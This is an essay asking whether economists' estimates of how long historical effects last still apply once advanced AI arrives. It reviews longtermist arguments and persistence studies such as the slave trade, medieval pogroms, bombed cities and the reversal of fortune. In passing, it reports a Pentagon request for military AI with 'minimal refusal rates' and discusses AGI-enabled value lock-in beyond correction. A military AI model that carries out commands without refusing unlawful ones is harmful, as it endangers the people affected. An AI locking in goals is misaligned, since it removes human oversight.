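# Whether historical persistence rates apply to a world transformed by advanced AI

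## The question and the ideas it rests on

Historical persistence is the continued causal effect of an event or choice on outcomes long after it happened. Economists measure it by comparing places that an event hit hard with places it mostly missed, sometimes centuries later. Philosophers use the findings to judge how long present actions will matter, and so how much weight the distant future should have in today's decisions. This assumes that effects will last about as long in the future as they did in the past. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, including research, could make that assumption false. It might wipe out the results of today's choices sooner than history suggests, or preserve them for longer than anything has lasted so far.

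One such choice is whose instructions a government's AI systems must follow, and within what limits. The US Department of Defense now tells its buyers to write two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", into contracts for language models, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that seems to violate them. In September, Biddle (2026) published contract papers in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. In these papers, the department asked OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for a system with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom refuses a military command. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the signed contract contains the clause.

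This will probably still matter somewhat in ten years. The OpenAI deal runs for two years and its models will be obsolete soon after, but buyers copy old contract language into new contracts and engineers build on what they have. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on AI risk, argues more generally that early decisions about architectures, datasets and governance carry over into the properties of later systems. Whether the effect will last 100 years is much less clear. For it to last ten thousand years, about twice the age of writing, something quite unlike a procurement rule would have to sustain it.

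An action matters, in this sense, only while the world differs from how it would have been without that action. Suppose officials insist in 2026 that military AI must refuse unlawful orders, and in 2040 every army independently adopts the same rule. The rule may still stand in 2100, but the 2026 decision stopped making a difference in 2040. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney (2022) therefore requires that both the state an action brings about and the state that would have held without it tend to last. Effective Thesis' *Historical Persistence and Contingency*, a guide to research topics, draws the same distinction between persistence (how long a feature of the world lasts) and contingency (how much of it traces back to a particular decision).

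### Decay, hazard and half-life

Some effects shrink a little every year, as a wage gap between two towns does when workers move, while others stay whole until something ends them, as a constitution does until a coup. For effects that shrink, the persistence rate is the share that survives each unit of time, and the decay rate is the share that disappears. For effects that end all at once, the corresponding quantity is the hazard, the chance per unit of time that an effect still present will end. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a shrinking effect to disappear or, for effects that end all at once, for the chance of survival to fall to one half.

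If the hazard $h$ is the same at every moment, then in each short interval $dt$ the surviving share loses a fraction $h\,dt$ of itself, and the share surviving after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}.$$

Adding up the surviving share over all future time gives the average duration, $\int_0^\infty e^{-ht}\,dt = 1/h$. Setting $S(t)$ to one half gives the half-life, $\ln 2 / h$. So a hazard of 1% a year means an average duration of 100 years and a half-life of about 69. The average is longer because a few effects survive for a very long time. The formula also covers gradual fading, because an effect that shrinks at 1% a year has the same expected size at every date as one with a 1% yearly hazard.

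| Hazard per year | Half-life | Average duration | Left after 10 years | After 100 years | After 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 years | 10 years | 37% | 0.005% | effectively nothing |
| 1% | 69 years | 100 years | 90% | 37% | effectively nothing |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 10,000 years | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

Small changes in the hazard make little difference over a decade but a very large one over ten millennia, so the number matters a great deal to people who think about the far future. Tarsney models a civilisation that spreads through space, so the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. Any constant hazard above zero eventually overtakes that growth, and the size of the hazard determines when. He calls the hazard, $r$, both the most consequential number in his model and the hardest to estimate.

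A constant hazard has no memory: an effect that has lasted 500 years is exactly as likely to end next year as one that began yesterday. Nothing guarantees that real effects behave this way. When the hazard changes over time, the surviving share after $T$ years is

$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right),$$

so what counts is the total hazard that the effect has been through. Tarsney keeps $r$ constant partly for simplicity and partly because he wants assumptions unfavourable to his own side. But his clock starts only 1,000 years from now, by which time, he thinks, any present period of unusual danger will plausibly have mostly passed. The AI transition, the period in which advanced AI is developed and reshapes the economy and the distribution of power, would very likely fall inside the thousand years that he leaves out.

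### Thorstad's argument from the historical record

*The scope of longtermism*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes the best-developed use of persistence research in this debate. Thorstad defines longtermism roughly as the thesis that in a large class of decisions, the best thing to do is what is best for the long-term future. He argues that this class, though not necessarily empty, is much smaller than longtermists suppose, because for most options the expected long-run effects are too small to outweigh the short-run ones.

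His first reason is what he calls rapid diminution. Larger long-run impacts of an option are usually less probable, and the option's expected value depends on how fast the probability drops as size increases. If an impact ten times as large is only five times less likely, each step up in size adds more to the expected value than the step before, and the total can become astronomical. If it is a hundred times less likely, each step adds less and the total stays modest. Thorstad illustrates the modest case with a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equivalent to ten lives saved. The chance of an impact more than five times that size is then below one in a million.

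To argue that most options look like this, Thorstad appeals to persistence studies, the field of economics that looks for lasting effects of past events, and reads its results as largely negative. Even the bombing of Japanese and Vietnamese cities, for instance, had no economic effect that researchers could detect half a century later. He accepts that the field has found some candidates for lasting effects. But they are few, critics dispute many of them, and most of the events behind them also had enormous effects at the time, so they are poor examples of a long-run effect that dwarfs the short-run one.

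His second reason, washing out, would apply even if effects lasted forever. An action might change the far future a great deal but be nearly as likely to make it worse as better, so the good and bad possibilities cancel in expectation. For example, a driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. Rome's sacking of Carthage certainly shaped the modern world, but Thorstad argues that even now it is very hard to say whether for good or ill.

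He backs this up with a model that he adapts from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Start with no idea whether an action's long-run value is positive or negative, so that the estimate is centred on zero with variance $\sigma_U^2$. Then receive a forecast $s$ whose error has variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The reasonable estimate is now $D \cdot s$, where

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_\epsilon^2/\sigma_U^2}.$$

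If the error variance is nine times the prior variance, $D$ is one tenth, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved should count as 100. As forecasts get noisier, $D$ approaches zero. Thorstad adds that almost nobody has tested forecasts over centuries, that leading forecasters mostly refuse to make them, and that "value" combines health, population, education and much else, each hard to predict.

Thorstad uses "washing out" to mean that effects cancel, which causes some confusion because other writers use it for effects that simply fade. One of his cases shows the difference. Effective altruists, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, put at least thirty million dollars into OpenAI in the hope of steering the industry towards safety. The money may have achieved little because the sector is large, rich and hard to shift, which would be rapid diminution.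 It may instead have done a lot of harm by funding a company that will go on to build dangerous systems. Washing out arises because this possible harm offsets the possible benefit.

Thorstad allows exceptions. The Space Guard Survey, a US programme that has mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre for $70 million, may well have been worth funding mainly for the sake of the far future. The value of preventing extinction does not diminish rapidly because, he writes, "Not being extinct is a status that can last for a very long time". Harris (2023) condensed the paper for a wider audience in *Summary*, and a reader, Artūrs Kaņepājs, replied that longtermists already concentrate on extinction and similar absorbing states. Nobody can leave an absorbing state, so its exit hazard is zero. The scope of Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on how many states other than extinction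 have exit hazards close to zero, and AI might change that number.

### The premise about the future, and three predictions

Inferring that few present actions will have large lasting effects because few past events did requires a further premise, that whatever ended the effects of past events will go on ending effects at about the same pace. Thorstad doesn't defend this premise. He discusses AI as a risk that is hard to forecast and a sector that is hard to influence, but never asks whether it could change how long effects last. This is a problem of external validity, which concerns whether an effect estimated in one setting holds in another. The historical record comes from farming and industrial societies, two technological regimes (long periods with a characteristic way of producing and rate of growth). In both, people died after some decades, had children who disagreed with them, and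 ran every institution themselves.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, disputes the premise. MacAskill grants that civilisation has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins even though the ball ends up in one slot. I think the analogy supports only a narrow conclusion.

It shows that past flux does not guarantee future flux, but by itself it gives no reason to believe that the wheel is slowing down. To show that, MacAskill needs claims about what AI will do.

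Military adoption, at least, is quick. Biddle reports that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to build military prototypes, and that in 2026 the Pentagon was already seeking to run them across its classified networks. The size of the wider change is disputed. MacAskill expects AI to drive explosive technological development over years or decades. Some researchers still hold that the danger from AI will build up gradually, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticizes such scenarios.

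One prediction is that advanced AI will make the effects of earlier choices disappear faster. New technologies have often upset existing power structures, as Forethought's essay itself observes, so if AI speeds up invention, it should also speed up this loss. A rule about military chatbots would become obsolete, as rules about cavalry did, but sooner.

The opposite prediction is unprecedented durability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, since such institutions need not depend on mortal staff with goals of their own. They say little about how likely this is. Such institutions would produce lock-in, an event after which the range of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of society is much smaller than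 before. The two predictions can come true one after the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a period of enormous change that could let regimes entrench themselves and then last for an extremely long time.

AI might also change little. It could turn out to be one more general-purpose technology, with families, laws and geography still transmitting the past at about the same rate as before. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) calls it unclear how large and how lasting the effects of AI will be. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that any one power will take over and impose stable values everywhere, because he is sceptical of the sudden AI takeoff that he thinks this would require. His doubt removes one route to durability but is not evidence that hazards will stay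 the same. The main argument for expecting little change is that it is the default when nobody can show otherwise.

An invented example shows how far apart the predictions are. Suppose a choice's effect faces a hazard of 1% a year for the 20 years before the AI transition. If the hazard then stays at 1%, 37% of the effect is left a century after the choice. If it jumps to 10%, 0.03% is left, and if it drops to 0.01%, 81% is left. After 10,000 years, 30% is left if the hazard dropped to 0.01%, and effectively nothing is left in the other two cases.

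Suppose someone gives each case a one-in-three chance. The expected share left after 10,000 years is about 10%, all of it from the durable case. Averaging the three hazards before applying the formula would wrongly give zero. So even a fairly small probability of extreme durability can account for most of the expected influence of a present choice on the far future. Tarsney acknowledges that, on this reasoning, the case for longtermism may rest on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Many people don't accept that as a guide to action.

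Thorstad's second argument would also remain unanswered even if effects lasted. Forethought's essay accepts that, besides lasting, an effect must be one that could easily not have happened, and it must change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction. If nobody can tell whether a military AI that rarely refuses makes the distant future better or worse, the expected long-run value of choosing such an AI is close to zero, even with a hazard rate of zero.

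## What statistical studies of the distant past have found

Thorstad's case for rapid diminution leans on persistence studies, so its strength depends on what the economists behind them measured. They start with a set of places, usually countries, districts or towns. For each place $i$ they record how hard a past event hit it, $p_i$, and some later outcome, $y_i$, and then estimate

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta p_i + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

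$X_i$ holds the controls, such as population or climate, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything the equation leaves out. The main interest is $\beta$, the difference in the later outcome between places with the same controls that is associated with one more unit of the past event.

Past events rarely struck places at random. If slave raiders preferred regions that were already poor, those regions might be poor today even without the raids, and $\beta$ would combine the effects of the raids and the earlier poverty. Economists therefore look for variation that is close to random. Some use an instrument, a variable that changed how hard the event hit a place but affects the later outcome only through the event. Others compare places just either side of a boundary that officials drew for unrelated reasons, since those places should otherwise be alike.

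Both methods can fail. In *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, the economic historians Guinnane and Hoffman (2022) describe an example. Two researchers compared places near the line between German-run France and the Vichy zone, treating the line's position as practically random. They found fewer attacks on German targets on the Vichy side and attributed the difference to the collaborating government. But the German army had drawn the line to keep the main dual-track railways on its own side, and many of the attacks were on those railways.

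### Three effects that seem to have lasted

In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, the economist Nathan Nunn (2008) used shipping records and documents on slaves' ethnic origins to estimate how many people each of 52 African countries lost between 1400 and 1900. Countries that lost more people relative to their land area had lower incomes in 2000. As instruments, Nunn used the distances from each country to the places that bought slaves. Caribbean planters' demand for labour came from growing sugar, not from conditions in Africa, so distance should have affected African incomes only through the slave trades. He also found that slavers took the most people from areas that had been relatively prosperous, which counts against the idea that they picked poor ones. By his later calculation, about 72% of the income gap between Africa and the rest of the world would not exist without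 the slave trades, which is a very large effect to estimate from 52 countries.

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) used surveys of more than 20,000 people in 17 countries and found that members of heavily raided ethnic groups trusted their relatives, neighbours and local governments less. They used distance from the coast as an instrument for exposure to the slave trade. Distance from the coast did not predict trust in this way in other parts of the world, which is what one would expect if the slave trade explains the African pattern.

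Ploughing with animals takes upper-body strength, whereas men and women can share hoe work more evenly. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn (2013) examined whether the resulting division of labour outlived farming itself. Female labour-force participation is roughly 15 percentage points lower in countries whose ancestors traditionally used the plough than in countries whose ancestors did not. Their instrument for plough use was whether the land suited crops that reward ploughing, such as wheat and barley, or crops that don't, such as sorghum and millet. The pattern also appears among children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who share a country's laws and labour market but not a family history, so a practice thousands of years old seems to affect people who have never farmed.

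Research on Germany compares the same kind of outcome, anti-Semitism, in both periods. When the Black Death reached Europe in 1348, many towns accused their Jews of poisoning the wells and killed them. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) asked whether those towns were also more anti-Semitic almost 600 years later. They studied 325 towns that had Jewish communities in both periods and clear records of what happened during the plague. Pogroms had taken place in 235 of them (72%).

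Usable records for the 1920s exist for 320 of these towns. Physical attacks on Jews took place in 19 of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom (8.2%) and in 1 of the 88 towns without one (1.1%). The paper describes this as a roughly sixfold difference, which is fair, but the factor depends heavily on that one town. With two more attacks among the 88, the ratio would have been about 2.4. If the 20 attacks had been spread randomly across the 320 towns, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in 85, so luck is an unlikely explanation, provided that the towns are independent.

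The same pattern appears in voting. In the 1928 election, when the Nazi Party still campaigned hard on anti-Semitism, its vote share averaged 3.6% and was 1.4 percentage points higher in towns with a medieval pogrom. Voigtländer and Voth also compared each pogrom town with its two nearest neighbours that had been peaceful in 1349, typically about 20 miles away. Attacks in the 1920s were 8.2 percentage points more common in the pogrom towns. In 1928 the Nazis won 8.1% of the vote in Wertheim, which had a medieval pogrom, and 1.6% in Königheim, 6.4 miles away, which did not.

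Still, 92% of the towns with a medieval pogrom saw no attack in the 1920s, and the medieval pogroms and the controls together account for only about 5% of the variation between towns in these attacks. Even if the study's interpretation is right, medieval hatred left a detectable trace six centuries later but did not fix a town's character. The study also found that the trace was weaker in some kinds of town than in others.

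### Bombed cities that recovered

American bombing in 1944 and 1945 destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used it to measure how long a shock to a city's size lasts, with data on about 300 cities. Their model comes closer than most of this literature to estimating a persistence rate. A city's (log) share of the national population is a fixed level $\Omega_i$, set by things like harbours and flat land, plus a deviation $\epsilon_{it}$ that carries over from one period to the next:

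$$s_{it} = \Omega_i + \epsilon_{it}, \qquad \epsilon_{i,t+1} = \rho\,\epsilon_{it} + \nu_{i,t+1}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of a shock that survives a period and $\nu$ is a new shock. If bombing pushes a city below its usual level, its growth in the next period should be $(\rho - 1)$ times the shock. A coefficient of zero means the damage is permanent, and a coefficient of minus one means the city recovers completely. Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to isolate the part of wartime population change that bombing caused, and estimated a coefficient close to minus one for the years after 1947. The typical bombed city regained its old relative size within about 15 years.

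Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland (2011), in *The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, studied 584 districts from the heaviest bombing campaign in history. They used distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border, as an instrument for bombing intensity, because bombing was heaviest near it. They found no robust harmful effect on poverty rates, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density by 2002.

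These results are strong evidence against the idea that big shocks generally have lasting effects. But Japan's bombed cities recovered because their harbours were still there and survivors still owned land and had families nearby. Davis and Weinstein also found that the regional pattern of population in Japan had been quite stable for thousands of years. The Japanese evidence therefore shows both a shock whose effect had a half-life of a few years and a geographical influence that has barely faded. Whether the effects of a present choice fade or last depends on whether it disturbs a system that tends to return to its old state or changes the state to which the system returns.

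### How noise can look like a cause

All the positive results rely on a $t$-statistic, the estimate of $\beta$ divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 is considered unlikely to be due to chance. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that each place supplies independent information, so the standard error shrinks as the number of places grows. But neighbouring places are not independent. They share weather, soil, rulers and trade, so a map of almost anything has patches of high and low values. The patches on two unrelated maps will often line up by chance, and the usual formula counts each match as dozens of separate confirmations.

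A textbook approximation shows the size of the problem. Suppose the towns fall into regions of $m$ towns each, and let $r_p$ and $r_\varepsilon$ be the correlations between two towns of the same region in the historical variable and in the unexplained part of the outcome. The true variance of the estimate is then larger than the naive one by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\,r_p\,r_\varepsilon.$$

If a study covers 320 towns in 20 regions of 16, and the explanatory variable and the error each have a within-region correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the estimate is 4.75 times the naive one. The true standard error is then about 2.2 times the naive one, and a reported $t$ of 4, which looks like strong evidence, is really about 1.8.

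Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested how much this matters. He generated maps of random noise with realistic patchiness and substituted them for the historical variables in 27 studies from leading journals. In many cases the noise predicted the modern outcome at least as well as the real history had. When he instead replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical variable often predicted that too. In a later version, Timothy Conley and Kelly (2024) re-examined 30 prominent studies with corrected standard errors, and few of the results came close to conventional significance. Morten Jerven and Marvin Suesse (2025), in *On the Persistence of Persistence*, reviewed the literature on Africa and reported that some of its best-known findings did not replicate.

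Defenders of these studies reasonably reply that real historical causes also cluster by region. Slave raiding hit neighbouring peoples together, so a correction that removes every smooth regional pattern may remove part of a true effect, and an effect that loses statistical significance is not necessarily zero. In a 2021 review, Voth separated studies that link like with like, such as medieval and modern anti-Semitism, from those that link unlike things, such as a non-economic event and today's income. The like-with-like studies need a shorter chain of causes. The German result also holds in comparisons of towns 20 miles apart, which remove much of the regional pattern. Studies of whole countries have no such close comparison and are probably more exposed to Kelly's objection.

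### The dispute over the German towns

The German study has had the closest scrutiny. Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) re-ran its 1928 vote regression to see how much the result depended on a few unusual towns. When they estimated the difference in vote share at the median instead of the average, which makes extreme values matter much less, the gap fell from 1.42 percentage points to 0.29, too small to distinguish from zero. Sixteen towns had far higher Nazi votes than the regression predicted, and fourteen of them were in Bavaria.

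They explain this by historical coincidence. In 1349 Bavaria had unusually divided rulers, and where several authorities shared the taxes from a Jewish community, none had much reason to defend it. In Regensburg, the mayor, council and leading citizens acted together and stopped the mob. In Nuremberg, a new, indebted city council let the massacre go ahead. Centuries later, Hitler happened to begin his career in Bavaria, where he could raise money and speak freely while Prussia banned him from speaking. In 1928 the Nazi party won 8.8% of the vote in the Bavarian towns and 2.3% in the rest.

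Guinnane and Hoffman put the point algebraically. Let $s$ be a town's true, unobservable anti-Semitism. A pogrom is an imperfect sign of it, $p = s + u$, where $u$ collects the other causes of pogroms, such as weak rulers. The later vote is $y = \alpha s + e$, where $e$ collects its other causes, such as local party offices. A regression of $y$ on $p$ then tends towards

$$\beta \to \frac{\alpha\,[\mathrm{var}(s) + \mathrm{cov}(s,u)] + \mathrm{cov}(s,e) + \mathrm{cov}(u,e)}{\mathrm{var}(p)}.$$

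If $u$ and $e$ are unrelated to each other and to $s$, measurement error only makes $\beta$ too small. But if towns with weak medieval rulers also tended to have strong Nazi organisations, $\mathrm{cov}(u,e)$ is positive, and $\beta$ can be positive even if anti-Semitism did not persist at all ($\alpha = 0$).

In *Response to Guinnane and Hoffman*, Voigtländer and Voth (2022) gave a good reply to an earlier draft of Guinnane and Hoffman's criticism. A high Nazi vote throughout Bavaria can't create the result by itself, because Bavarian towns were no more likely than others to have had a pogrom (71% against 72% overall), and a separate term for Bavaria absorbs its higher average. The result would be misleading only if the Bavarian towns with weak rulers in 1349 also tended to have strong party offices in 1928, and they say their critics gave no evidence of that. Guinnane and Hoffman do observe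 that ten of the fourteen Bavarian outliers are in Franconia, where rule had been especially fragmented and the party was especially well organised. That is suggestive, but it concerns only the outliers and doesn't show that the two factors went together across Bavarian towns in general.

With Bavaria left out, four of the six outcomes remain statistically significant, but the attacks of the 1920s and the 1928 vote do not. In their later *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, Voigtländer and Voth accuse their critics of "reverse p-hacking", meaning searching for a specification that makes a result lose significance. They add, correctly, that a result can lose significance without changing much. For example, the estimate for 1920s attacks fell from 6.1 points to 4.6, a change well within the margin of error.

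The vote is a different matter, because its estimate shrinks whichever side does the checking.

| Estimate of the extra Nazi vote in 1928 | Run by | Percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original regression | Voigtländer and Voth | 1.42 | Yes |
| Outside Bavaria, with a separate pogrom effect for Bavaria | Voigtländer and Voth | 0.86 | Barely (p = 0.062) |
| Bavaria left out | Voigtländer and Voth | 0.69 | No (p = 0.117) |
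| Unusual towns given less weight, with a separate Bavarian average | Voigtländer and Voth | 0.5 | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| Difference at the median | Guinnane and Hoffman | 0.29 | No |

Every estimate is positive, but every check gives a smaller number than the original. The most reasonable conclusion is that towns with medieval pogroms voted somewhat more for the Nazis, though outside Bavaria the difference was probably well under a percentage point. It is less certain what persisted. Guinnane and Hoffman found that medieval pogroms also predict a higher 1924 vote for the liberal DDP, which had strong Jewish support. That is hard to explain if pogroms measure anti-Semitism. When Voigtländer and Voth ran the test in their own three specifications, the 1924 link was positive but only marginally significant in two of them, and they found no significant link with the DDP's vote in 1928.

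Joseph Francis has since recoded the historical sources with large language models and concluded that the result was fragile. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) say that he changed about 8% of the codings and made many linguistic and historical mistakes. They report that most individual outcomes and their combined index of anti-Semitism remain significant even with his data.

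### Why there is no persistence rate to take from this

If the German finding is sound, someone might want to turn it into a decay rate for a model like Tarsney's. The correlation between having a pogrom in 1349 and having an attack in the 1920s is 0.17. If the link started at 1 and faded at a constant rate for 575 years, it lost 0.31% a year, which gives a half-life of about 225 years. At that rate, almost nothing would be left after 10,000 years.

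But the data from the same two dates also fit a link that fell to 0.17 within a century and then stopped falling, in which case 17% would remain after 10,000 years. They also fit a link that started at 0.5, because a pogrom was a poor measure of local feeling even in 1349, which gives a half-life of about 370 years. Two observations aren't enough to distinguish these histories, and most persistence studies have only two. The bombing studies do better because they follow recovery soon after the shock, but the effects of the bombing were over within decades.

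Published effects are also a selected group, because researchers look for old events that seem to matter now and studies that find an effect are easier to publish. If 1,000 past events had effects that each faced a hazard of 1% a year, two or three of those effects would remain after 600 years. An economist who studied only the survivors would correctly conclude that effects can last for centuries, but might wrongly infer a hazard far below 1%. Kelly's noise problem also makes the hazard look lower, by adding effects that never existed.

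Selection also weakens Thorstad's inference. He observes that the field has found only a few candidates for lasting effects. But nobody knows how many events economists have tested, or how many of those tests could have detected an effect of plausible size, so this count does not give a rate. The short list is some evidence that durable effects are rare, but much weaker evidence than a survey of randomly chosen events would be.

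The equation at the start of this section has a more basic limit. Anything that affected all the places equally goes into $\alpha$, and $\beta$ picks up only the differences between them. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but a comparison of German towns cannot detect any effect it had on all of them equally. Miguel and Roland's method likewise cannot detect a loss that the war imposed on the whole of Vietnam, because it compares districts. Longtermists mostly care about changes to the course of the whole world, which this method is worst at detecting. If every army copied the same clause about refusals from one Pentagon contract, the clause could shape military AI for centuries without creating any difference between countries that a regression could detect.

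## What the Industrial Revolution did to older advantages

Economists have rough figures for the relative wealth of countries at several dates instead of the usual two. These figures show a ranking that held for centuries and then changed at about the time of the Industrial Revolution, the shift from farming and handicrafts to factory production that began in eighteenth-century Britain. No earlier change of technological regime is as well documented, so the Industrial Revolution is the natural place to study how such a change affects inherited advantages.

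### Rich colonies that became poor

In *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), the economists Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson compared countries that European powers had colonised since 1500. Nobody measured national income in 1500, so they used two stand-ins. The first is the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000. A country can feed large towns only if its farmers produce a surplus and can transport it. In data from around 1900, countries with ten percentage points more town dwellers had 46% higher incomes on average. The second is the number of people per square kilometre of arable land, because before industrialisation only productive land could support many people. Density is a weaker guide, as the economists acknowledge, because crowding can also make people poor.

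In the 41 former colonies with figures for towns, income per head in 1995 was lower where more people had lived in towns in 1500. The coefficient is −0.078, with a standard error of 0.026. Because the outcome is the logarithm of income, this means that a country with ten percentage points fewer town dwellers in 1500 was a little more than twice as rich in 1995. In the 91 former colonies with figures for density, the coefficient is −0.38 (standard error 0.06), so 10% more people per square kilometre in 1500 goes with about 4% less income. Bolivia was seven times as densely settled as Argentina, which by this formula makes Argentina about twice as rich. (The paper gives three times, which is close to the real gap, but $7^{0.38}$ is only 2.1.)

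Decay can shrink a lead but not reverse it, so no rate of decay could produce this pattern. In 1500, about 9.2% of people in Guatemala lived in towns and nobody in Uruguay did. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate from this that Guatemala was then 42% richer. If that lead had faded by 1% a year, Guatemala would still have been about a quarter of a percent richer in 1995. Instead, Uruguay was about twice as rich as Guatemala by then, as the regression predicts.

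The result holds up in most of their checks. With controls for latitude, climate, natural resources, colonising power or religion, the coefficient on towns stays between −0.058 and −0.088, and the coefficient on density between −0.30 and −0.37. They also grouped the colonies into 14 older civilisations, because the 41 countries are not independent observations. Belize, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Honduras all have the same town figure of 9.2%, for example, and India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka all have 8.5%. The grouping gave a coefficient of −0.117 with a standard error of 0.052, which is still significant, but only just.

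### When the order changed

Acemoglu and colleagues tracked the growth of towns in the New World from 800 to 1920. The colonies with few towns in 1500, such as the future United States, Canada and Argentina, overtook Mexico, Peru, Bolivia and Central America at some point between 1750 and 1850. If plunder and epidemics had caused this reversal, it should have come in the sixteenth century, because both followed quickly on European conquest.

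Other figures give similar dates. In 1750, India produced more industrial goods per head than the future United States (7 compared with 4, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100), and China produced about twice as much per head as the United States. The historian Angus Maddison's income estimates put India, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico ahead of the United States in 1700 and behind it by 1820.

The link with factories is weaker than these dates suggest. The town figures are 50 years apart, which is too coarse to show what happened first. The paper's evidence for industrial growth in the United States covers 1840 to 1900, when manufacturing output per head more than quadrupled and farm output per head rose by about 30%. But the United States had already passed the older civilisations by 1840. Industry probably widened the gap enormously, but the gap may have begun for another reason.

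### Why factories would favour some colonies

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the reversal to institutions, the rules that decide who can own property, invest and hold power. They distinguish institutions of private property, which protect a broad section of society, from extractive institutions, which leave most people at the mercy of a small elite.

In densely settled places, colonisers could force people to work in mines and plantations, and could often take over an existing system of tribute. Sparsely settled places had little to extract and plenty of room, so Europeans moved there in large numbers and demanded rights for themselves. In Argentina, for example, a large Spanish expedition founded Buenos Aires in 1536 but could not enslave enough people nearby to grow its food. The starving Spaniards moved upriver to Asunción, in today's Paraguay, where the population was denser, and enslaved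 people there. Europeans colonised Argentina later, with more settlers and little forced labour.

When wealth came mainly from land, these differences may have mattered little, because a planter elite with secure property could run plantations well enough. But industry needed investment from people outside the elite, who had no protection against the elite seizing their profits. The elite also had reasons to block them, since new industries could enrich its rivals and threaten its power. Institutions that had been moderately harmful therefore became much more so once industrialization was possible.

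To test this, they estimated

$$y_{it} = \mu_t + \delta_i + \pi X_{it} + \phi\,(X_{it} \times T_t) + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the industrial output per head of country $i$ in year $t$, $\mu_t$ captures effects common to all countries in a year, and $\delta_i$ captures fixed differences between countries. $X_{it}$ is a score from 1 to 7 for how tightly law and other bodies constrain a country's rulers, and $T_t$ is Britain's industrial output, a proxy for the opportunity to industrialise. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much more institutions matter as that opportunity grows. Its estimate is 0.132, with a standard error of 0.026.

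Between 1800 and 1913, Britain's index rose 99 points, from 16 to 115. The United States scored about 6 points higher than India on institutions, so the formula predicts that American output per head would rise by $0.132 \times 6 \times 99 \approx 78$ points more than Indian output. The actual difference was 121 points, because the American index rose from 9 to 126 while the Indian index fell from 6 to 2.

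If this is right, industrialisation erased the advantage of having been rich in 1500 and amplified the effects of institutions that colonisers had set up long before. A choice about property rights in the seventeenth century could have had a modest effect on income in 1750 and a huge one in 1900, although the institutions had hardly changed. Someone who measured the effect in 1750 and applied a decay rate would have wrongly predicted that it would shrink.

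The evidence for this mechanism is thinner than the evidence for the reversal. The output regression covers only eight countries, and four of them are the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Anything else that set those four apart and grew in importance over the nineteenth century would also make $\phi$ positive.

### Doubts about the figures for 1500

Those four countries, which economists call the neo-Europes, also account for much of the results for towns. The table gives the regression coefficients that Acemoglu and colleagues reported separately for each historian's data, with standard errors in brackets.

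| Source of the town figures | All former colonies | Without the neo-Europes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined series | −0.078 (0.026) | −0.046 (0.026) |
| Bairoch only | −0.126 (0.032) | −0.089 (0.033) |
| Eggimann only | −0.041 (0.019) | −0.022 (0.018) |
| Chandler only | −0.057 (0.019) | −0.040 (0.019) |

The coefficient is always negative, but its size varies threefold depending on the source, and without the neo-Europes it is hard to distinguish from zero in two of the four rows. The data also involve a good deal of judgement. The combined series gives nine countries, including Brazil and Chile, a value of exactly zero.

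In *The reversal of fortune thesis reconsidered*, Bandyopadhyay and Green (2012) used a different measure of urbanisation that covers more countries and found a positive but insignificant correlation between urbanisation before colonisation and income today. They also recalculated population density with what they consider better figures for arable land, and its negative relationship with income today was no longer robust. In a 2010 version of the paper from the London School of Economics, they concluded that there was at best a reversal for the neo-Europes alone, and at worst none for the other former colonies.

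The density figure for Egypt is certainly odd. Chanda and Putterman (2005), in *Early Starts, Reversals, and Catchup in the Process of Economic Development*, point out that the main source gives arable land for Egypt but not for many other countries, which puts Egypt's density at about 100 people per square kilometre, more than four times India's. But Acemoglu and colleagues had also divided every country's population in 1500 by its arable land in 1995, and the coefficient was −0.41, slightly stronger than before. So the weakness of the density data does not by itself make the reversal disappear, and which land figures are best remains disputed.

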